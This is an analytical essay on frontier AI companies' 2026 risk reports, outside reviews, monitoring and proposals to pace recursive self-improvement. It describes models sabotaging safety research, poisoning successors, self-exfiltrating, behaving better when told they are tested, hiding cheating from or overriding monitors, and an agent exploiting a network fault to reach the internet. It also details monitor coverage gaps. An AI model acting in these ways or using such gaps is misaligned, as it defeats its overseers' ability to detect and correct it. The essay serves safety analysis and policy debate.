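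Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. It could sabotage particular safety research or quietly do all safety research badly. It could help later models that share its aims by hiding flaws in code or by poisoning their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

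The list excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Mowshowitz considers the list too narrow. He points out that the trouble at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in mostly involved incidental harm, including damage to the training process.

### How the claims fit together

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. Eight claims support its estimates, which are mostly in words rather than numbers.

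| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
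| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover the dangers well enough |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose is low |

Tests should reveal pervasive misalignment, which appears in a wide range of situations, but they miss context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in sufficiently narrow ones. Mowshowitz doubts that this distinction is very reassuring, because the context could be any situation that the model classifies with high confidence as not a test.

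Claim 1 is an inability argument, but it is narrower than the claim that a model cannot run AI research by itself. It concerns "covert capabilities", which are abilities to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control its models. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan in secret, disguise its actions or hide other abilities from a test. Anthropic's evidence is that its models did poorly in tests of reasoning without writing the steps down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Those results are hard to interpret because a model good at hiding its abilities might do badly on purpose.

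Claim 3 depends heavily on Claim 1. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5 and Model 2 resemble earlier models in which it found no severe pervasive misalignment. It adds that models it deliberately trained to misbehave did so visibly, that its normal training was unlikely to produce such misalignment, and that its alignment tests would probably have revealed it. Most of this reasoning works only if the models are bad at hiding misconduct, because it relies on the lack of visible misconduct as evidence that there is none.

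One of Anthropic's experiments shows how a model's behaviour can mislead testers. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. On tasks without a score or grader, the model still seemed well aligned. On one coding test, it cheated significantly less when researchers said it was a test for cheating, and it often wrote that it was holding back because the test called for it. When researchers said they would check for cheating, the model often tried to hide what it had done or override the monitor. The researchers could see the problem because the model wrote down its reasons. If it hadn't, the lower rate of cheating might have looked like an improvement in its aims.

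For Claim 4, Anthropic has less evidence that the misalignment is absent. Although the claim is about misalignment, Anthropic relies partly on another inability argument, which is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and current models are not capable enough.

Claims 5 and 6 make up the monitoring argument. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts at harm the company could still reverse, that many of these attempts would be monitored, that the monitor would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the model.

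The chance of catching a model depends heavily on how many attempts it makes. A monitor that catches 8% of attempts has a 57% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts and about a 98% chance of catching at least one of fifty. But a model that needs only one attempt has a 92% chance of going undetected.

A rate that low is possible in some settings. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus 4.6 checks output from the most common agent tools, while Claude Opus 4.8 checks both instructions and output for a quarter of the potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. Coverage is only 0.2% for some other traffic. A filter then reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real misbehaviour. If a monitor checked 25% of attempts, recognised 80% of those and forwarded 40% of what it recognised, it would catch 8% of all attempts. Anthropic's overlapping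 monitors should do better on its most common tools and may do worse elsewhere.

Anthropic accepts that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of these gaps. It is also less confident about unknown pervasive misalignment, and in Claim 6 it calls prevention only "somewhat likely". Mowshowitz thinks even that is too optimistic. If pervasive misalignment is unknown, the company's checks have already missed it, so there is little reason to expect those checks to catch it in time.

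### One premise beneath both arguments

If Claim 1 is false, both misalignment tests and monitoring become less reliable. The invented figures below show how much this could matter. They assume that a model with severe unwanted aims would act on them, and that the chance of a model having such aims is 10% before any testing.

| | Claim 1 is true | Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that tests reveal the aims | 95% | 20% |
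| Chance that the aims exist despite clean tests | 0.6% | 8.2% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop the model | 10% | 80% |
| Overall chance of unprevented harm | 0.06% | 6.5% |

The overall chance rises more than a hundredfold, because a model that can hide well is more likely both to pass the tests and to get past the monitors. Even if Claim 1 had only a 5% chance of being false, that possibility would account for nearly 90% of the total risk.

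According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. It also lists limitations, including that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks. The misalignment section therefore covers a shared cause of failure.

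It is less clear how much this affected the conclusion. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions. That is a little unfair as regards the overall rating, which Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". But readers cannot tell from one rating for the whole case how much of the risk comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

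Anthropic also disclosed that its training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which would weaken both the tests behind Claim 1 and the monitors that read the reasoning.

The company also knows of some simple ways to disable its monitoring. When staff asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's most important weaknesses, neither model mentioned these methods. The models may not have known about them, but a model that knew and planned to use them would also have had reason to leave them out.

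### Automated research as a separate danger

In its section on automated research, Anthropic asks whether AI progress could become too fast to manage. It worries that rapid progress could shift power within and between countries, that models with dangerous aims could do unlimited harm while carrying out most research, and that automating AI research could intensify many other risks. In the most acute scenario, models would improve as much within a year as they would from a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective scale.

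Anthropic's capability threshold comes much earlier, at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" that is attributable to AI research automation. Anthropic describes this as a potential early warning of danger. In August it said that its models had not met the threshold, but that it was less confident of this than before.

The company also considered whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, and concluded that they could not. Part of the evidence came from CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that staff had encountered and solved at Anthropic. Anthropic excluded problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, and estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

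Model 2 scored eight points higher on CoBench than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced about three months before the July assessment date. At that rate, the score would reach 85% in a little over eight months. Three scores are a poor basis for a forecast, especially when one was lower than the one before it. CoBench tests how well a model diagnoses known problems, not how well it chooses what to research. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress.

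This section mentions models with dangerous aims, but the chain of claims about misalignment is elsewhere in the report and covers only present models, including ways they might corrupt later ones. Mowshowitz would have liked the company to project the risks from future models as well. Neither section estimates how soon faster research might produce a model for which Claim 1 is false, or whether the monitoring would be adequate for that model.

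The publication schedule adds to the problem. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic issues these assessments every three to six months. If research moved twice as fast as before, six to twelve months of progress at the old pace would occur between assessments. The August edition was also a month out of date when it appeared.

Anthropic plans to have stronger protections in place by the time its models reach the threshold. For example, it wants to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for problems. If these protections are working long before then, the inability and monitoring arguments can support each other. Otherwise, the company will rely on one after the other, and monitoring will still be unfinished as the inability argument weakens. Mowshowitz judged in August that Anthropic was not close to completing all the measures.

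### METR's three reviews

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Many standard tests had become too easy to support this claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May, says the case therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

METR objected to the survey's size, its framing of the questions and its limited choice of answers. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people surveyed at random and all of them had said that the model could not replace a colleague, up to 17% of its staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

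METR's more serious objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which addressed the danger of full automation but missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then. Anthropic's August threshold covers this possibility because it counts acceleration without full automation.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the February evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic's rating was therefore probably right, but its report had not shown this.

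Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August claims about misalignment on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training contributed less to their confidence.

The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would have given similar results for a riskier model, the results are weak evidence that these models were safe. Examples left out of the public version of the report also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

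The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

METR's third review appeared on 5 November alongside its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, and drew on much more private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after 15 July. At twice its old pace, Anthropic could have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months. A review this late can reveal faults in a company's reasoning, but it gives little warning about the models the company is using by then.

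### Which argument carries the weight

Anthropic cites several reasons for reassurance, including its models' limited abilities, but METR's October reviewers relied mainly on those limits. The difference matters because a company can expect capability limits to weaken as its models improve.

Two hypothetical companies each protect themselves with capability limits, alignment training and monitoring, which fail independently of one another. At the first company, each protection fails in one dangerous situation in ten, so all three fail together in one in a thousand. At the second, capability limits fail in only one situation in 250, but the other two each fail in half, so the overall failure rate is also one in a thousand.

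If better models then remove the capability limits, the failure rate rises to one in 100 at the evenly protected company and to one in four at the company that relied mostly on capability limits. The second company's risk would then be 25 times the first's, though their safety looked identical before.

These numbers are invented, and real capability limits are unlikely to vanish all at once. A model might learn to hide its actions before it could do catastrophic harm, or it might become capable of such harm while still being easy to catch. But if the October review is right, Anthropic resembles the company that relied mostly on capability limits. It needs to know how long those limits will last, and its monitoring needs to be strong enough to work without them by then.

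The evidence on research speed should therefore affect how much confidence Anthropic places in its misalignment claims. If the pace of progress has doubled, a capability limit that once seemed likely to last a year may last only six months. Discussing research speed in a separate section makes this connection easy to miss.

Anthropic could reply that its claims need to hold only for the models it has assessed, and that it can assess new ones before staff use them widely. It did review Model 2 before wide use, and at first limited its use to areas with better controls. However, Mowshowitz reports that such reviews are much shorter than the main assessment, consist mostly of discussions among key staff, and depend largely or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. If a model's capabilities rose suddenly late in training, that evidence could be outdated by the time the company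 decides whether to deploy the model internally.

### How close Anthropic was to its threshold

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Brinsa reported that the company's private central estimate was just below a twofold speedup.

If the estimate was 1.97, just below the threshold, with a standard error of 0.2, there was about a 44% chance that the true figure was above the threshold. Anthropic's public statement that it had become less confident was accurate, but readers would have had little reason to think the chance was that high.

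Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep some of the evidence private, but publishing the approximate chance that it had crossed the threshold would probably have revealed little to competitors. The estimate was also hard to make. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about how to combine it.

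In a securities filing in autumn 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies tend to list possible risks broadly in such filings, so the wording alone does not show that Anthropic was likely to meet it. METR, however, thought Anthropic might already have met it by mid-July.

Crossing the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to stop. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or pause if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility could help if a threshold measured the wrong thing, but it also makes it easier for a company under competitive pressure to decide that a crossing does not matter.

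In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz predicts that companies would change or ignore a threshold if a model seemed harmless after crossing it, but would also respond to a clearly dangerous model that had not technically crossed one. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even when that requires real sacrifices, because they will find reasons to make exceptions when they are in a hurry to release a model.

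### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI defined two thresholds for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its models' abilities to the safeguards they require.

| Threshold | What has to happen | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early warning | AI automation doubles the pace of progress compared with the period before AI sped it up | Have stronger security, monitoring and testing in place |
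| OpenAI's High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Apply stronger security controls |
| OpenAI's Critical | A research agent becomes superhuman, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of its 2024 time for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's High threshold is closer to a measure of labour uplift, while Anthropic's threshold measures research acceleration. Suppose OpenAI's hypothetical assistant doubled each researcher's output. With compute unchanged and a labour exponent of 0.55, algorithms would improve about 1.5 times as fast. If algorithms supplied half of all progress and training compute supplied the rest, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. On these assumptions, a company would reach High well before Anthropic's threshold.

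OpenAI reported in July that none of its three GPT-5.6 models had reached High, while METR thinks Anthropic's models may have met the later threshold that month. Both could be correct, because the companies might use AI differently and a model can speed up many small tasks without matching an experienced engineer. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI was further from automated research than Anthropic or was applying a stricter test.

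Critical describes a much more extreme situation. One test for it is progress at five times the 2024 pace, so that what took six months in 2024 takes about five weeks. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that this pace would last, its models would by then have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning if the company recognised such an agent in time.

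These thresholds can show that an inability argument is weakening, but they don't measure whether monitoring still works. A company needs separate evidence that it can rely on its monitors in place of that argument.

### What publication and outside access made possible

Many of these criticisms were possible only because Anthropic published so much. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of the risk reports but now values them, and he thinks the company disclosed alarming information that it did not have to reveal. In one case, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring, and in another, a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, so on balance he found the report moderately encouraging. However, he found its arguments for low risk discouraging because he had expected stronger ones.

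Anthropic also published a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. Like Mowshowitz, Claude was concerned that a company that knows what its alignment tests measure may train its models to do well on them without fixing the underlying problem. The review is not independent, since Anthropic develops Claude, but Claude did not simply endorse the company's safety case.

Outside access has helped uncover some problems. A METR staff member who tested Anthropic's monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that gathering transcripts for METR also led the company's staff to discover the January cybersecurity incident.

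METR's access also increased during the year. In June, Anthropic gave METR only a little extra information for its evaluation of Mythos 5. For Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about capabilities and controls, and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026). It could also test the model for ten business days with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic could still edit the resulting summary, although METR approved the final text.

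Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an outside pilot study of the risk from misaligned agents inside AI companies, conducted for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A common assessment could make the companies' safety claims easier to compare than they are when each company defines its own thresholds.

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards across the industry. Publishing a detailed risk report fits that strategy, but it exposes the company to criticism that a more secretive rival would avoid. The known flaws in Anthropic's case are therefore not evidence that its safeguards are worse than those of companies that publish less.

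In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic also provided them with company hardware and workspace, and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Reviewers with this access could examine new models and monitoring changes right away instead of waiting months for the next report.

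## Measures to keep oversight ahead of capability

Outside reviewers may be able to examine a new model on its first day, but this helps little if staff are already using it to develop its successor. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted rules that allow for more checks, and others proposed stricter ones. There is little evidence on how well any of these rules work, and most of it consists of forecasts of how much a rule would slow AI progress, not how much it would improve oversight.

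### Delaying new models

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the six-week delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

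Both measures address the shrinking safety margin, and the 14-day wait also guards against a jump in ability. But the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the six-week delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

A six-week delay to pretraining can set Anthropic back by only days because research continues in the meantime. Its staff and agents keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, so the company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given. Suppose the new model would make research 10% faster. Over 42 days, the company misses 4.2 days' worth of progress, which it can make up in just under four days once it has the model. The loss is smaller still because the delayed run will start with any better methods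 found during the delay, and chips that would have been pretraining can run experiments instead. Lifland thinks the group's model only slightly underestimates the delay.

The forecast doesn't cover what Anthropic does with the time. Amodei says the company will use it mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and six weeks of that work could be worth far more than a three-day postponement. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, doubts that the delay is a real sacrifice and asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

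The 14-day wait should have a larger effect, because it applies to every new frontier model. Amodei also wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could lengthen. Lifland estimated how both waits would affect two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

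| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are this short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of models and no progress during the waits. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay is 84 days, more than twice the modelled delay. Amodei had written in September that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two", and all of these estimates are far shorter. Lifland's figures and those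 of Gould and Bostock come from the same model, though, so their agreement adds little confidence.

A wait could still help oversight more than it changes the forecasts. The company in the earlier example needs 14 days to test a new model and 42 to build and try out a stronger monitor. A 14-day wait lets it finish the tests before using the model in its research, and a 60-day wait also leaves time for the monitor. However, Anthropic's wait covers only capabilities research, so a new model could still work on safety research during those 14 days. Anthropic's risk report lists sabotage of safety research among the ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe.

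### Reviewing a model and stopping it

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge with each generation and make rigorous arguments difficult. Reviewing a model during training partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases start too late, but the danger of "paper safety" remains if the company that wants to continue the run also judges the documents.

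OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff start using a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring.

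The review before internal deployment therefore matters most for automated research. It comes just before the model gains access to the systems staff use to build the next model and isolation stops being the main protection. If the review misses a jump in ability, the company will have to monitor a model whose abilities it has underestimated.

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system goes down. According to 日本時事新聞, the halt doesn't depend on whether each researcher's program has an off switch. This is useful at OpenAI's scale, since the company had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

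The company's September incident shows how much time such a system could save. An agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job. The plan OpenAI announced in August allowed at most an hour, though it may not have been in force yet. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do, a faster switch would have made little difference.

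OpenAI now stops a job automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This works because internet access is easy to define and is never supposed to happen during training. An agent that quietly weakens an experiment gives no such signal, and the 35 seconds begin only after someone recognises the problem.

### Testing whether staff understand the work

A company can review every model and still lose track of how its agents built them, because AI produces more work than people can follow. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for this problem.

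An independent auditor chooses a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and questions the people who directed the work and accepted the results, as in an oral thesis examination. They must answer for the whole contribution, even if it includes hundreds of code changes or agent runs, and they can't use AI during the questioning. Together, their answers must cover every important aspect, though no one person has to know everything.

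Staff need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it, and good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis. They don't have to explain the internal causes of a model's behavior, since nobody in the industry can do this well.

Suppose agents propose 40 changes to the training data filter, and a team adopts the combination that scores best. The auditor asks why the filter now removes a certain kind of document, and nobody knows. The team must then stop developing the filter, and the company must hold any release that depends on it, until the team can show that it understands the change. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal a finding.

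Unlike a fixed waiting period, audits that can halt research people don't understand would slow down only that research. If AI let each researcher run ten times as many projects, the researcher would have to understand ten times as many or risk a halt. The audits would also give companies a reason to make agents' work easier to understand, which a waiting period doesn't.

Nobody knows how well audits of staff understanding would work. Bodkin and colleagues found no published safety regime for frontier AI that makes demonstrated understanding a condition for continuing development. They cite older experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and deferred less to automation, so the prospect of an audit might improve understanding. But staff could prepare by having an agent explain its work to them. They might then pass the audit while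 missing whatever the agent had left out, so an auditor would need to examine the work directly as well as question the staff.

### Where to draw the line

Several proposals would restrict recursive self-improvement itself, which requires defining it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson asks how to distinguish such self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model could be fairly safe when it tunes one program towards a fixed target, and much less safe when it can choose its own targets and edit the code that trains its successor. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should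 look like".

A more specific scheme appeared in July 2026 on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, in *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026). It has five levels:

| What AI does in research | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Gives ordinary assistance | No extra limits |
| Optimises towards a fixed target | Isolation and stored logs |
| Forms hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limited resources and permissions, compulsory outside tests |
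| Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Runs the full loop | No unsupervised development |

The scheme also divides the work so that one system can't both make a change and evaluate it, which addresses the problem of AI systems that check each other. In Anthropic's August figures, Claude led about 26% of the work, which would probably put the company below the level that requires a licence.

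US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban was law at the start of December.

A narrow ban would be hard to write well. If it covered only AI that builds its successor with no human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step. Bodkin and colleagues consider such approval meaningless when the employee doesn't understand the work. Research could also become dangerously fast well before AI could build its successor alone. If the ban covered any use of AI to improve AI, it would also forbid what Amodei calls mundane activities, such as using a model to write code that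 filters data.

Lawmakers could instead limit something easier to measure. Lifland favours caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, whereas Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei's approach interferes less with safe research, but it relies on capability tests and safety assessments, which could miss a hidden capability. Inspectors can check a compute cap without knowing what the models can do, but a cap wouldn't stop a company from using its allowed compute to find much better algorithms.

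### Why a developer might start the loop anyway

Many people at AI companies say they would prefer a slower pace, yet the companies don't slow down. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to show how this could be rational. Two players each decide whether to start a loop of recursive self-improvement. A player that starts one gains 1, and each loop does expected damage r to each player.

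If r is 0.75 and the damage from two loops adds up, the players face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does 0.25 better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. If r is 0.25, both are better off starting. If r is 1.5, neither should start, whatever the other does, because starting would harm a player more than it would benefit them.

The result changes if the damage doesn't accumulate from one loop to the next. For example, the loop might be either always disastrous or always harmless, with nobody knowing which. A second loop would then add no risk.

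| Who starts the loop | Damage adds up, r = 0.75 | Damage does not add up, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 for both | 0 for both |
| Only A | A gets 0.25, B gets −0.75 | A gets −0.5, B gets −1.5 |
| Both | −0.5 for both | −0.5 for both |

In the last column, A would never start the loop if it expected B to hold back. But if it expects B to start, the danger exists anyway, and joining in at least brings A the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but each may do so because the other does. He suggests they could reach this position gradually, if they were used to small candles and then only large ones were available. AI companies may similarly be carrying their old habit of pushing ahead into a more dangerous situation.

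The agreement the companies need depends on which game they are playing. In the flammable house game, it only has to reassure each company that the other will hold back. With r at 1.5, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will start is below one third. With r at 3, the cutoff rises to two thirds, so a company that fears the loop more needs less reassurance about its rival. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gains by starting even if it is certain that B won't, so an agreement needs a penalty larger than 0.25, or larger than 0.5 if inspectors would catch only half of violations. A clear red line helps in both games because it turns a gradual slide into a decision that others can observe.

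The companies may also disagree about r. If B thinks r is only 0.25, B will start regardless of what A does. In the version where damage isn't cumulative, A will then follow, even if A thinks r is 1.5. Reassurance can't prevent this, so an agreement would need penalties or evidence that changes B's mind. Conitzer's game has only two players and a single number for risk, and he thinks people don't yet understand the risks well enough to set that number.

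annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how outsiders could verify a waiting period. A company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The auditor could allow early use of a named version in an emergency. Training could continue throughout, because a ban on it would encourage companies to save fewer versions for testing and let untried improvements pile up. The fingerprint would show when the company registered a model, but inspectors would also need enough access to notice one it had never registered.

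### If one company slows down alone

The usual objection to slowing down alone is that it gives the lead to less careful companies. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley uses rough numbers to argue that a careful company makes a bad bet by stopping if things would go well 80% of the time with it in front but only 60% of the time with someone else in front.

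That holds if nobody else changes course. But suppose the company's decision to stop might lead to a general slowdown, under which things would go well 95% of the time. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of a slowdown is above about 57%. If the difference between the companies were smaller, say 80% against 75%, a 25% chance would be enough. The objection therefore depends on how much safer the leading company is, which the company is badly placed to judge.

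A leading company also influences its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices, and that Anthropic could still set an example from second place. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. This plan protects the lead better than an unconditional stop does, but it relies on the government recognising in time that talks have failed.

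The objection is weaker against what Anthropic has actually done. If the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, rivals gain only two or three days in the race towards them, although Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The commercial cost could be larger, since customers may have to wait longer for the next model. A company can therefore accept delays of this size on its own, especially if it uses them to finish tests and monitors. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

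A delay that long would need other companies and governments to take part. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since backed collective action by the leading companies, with government help to monitor and coordinate it. The paper's detailed proposals concern cybersecurity, and OpenAI promises specific ones on pacing soon.
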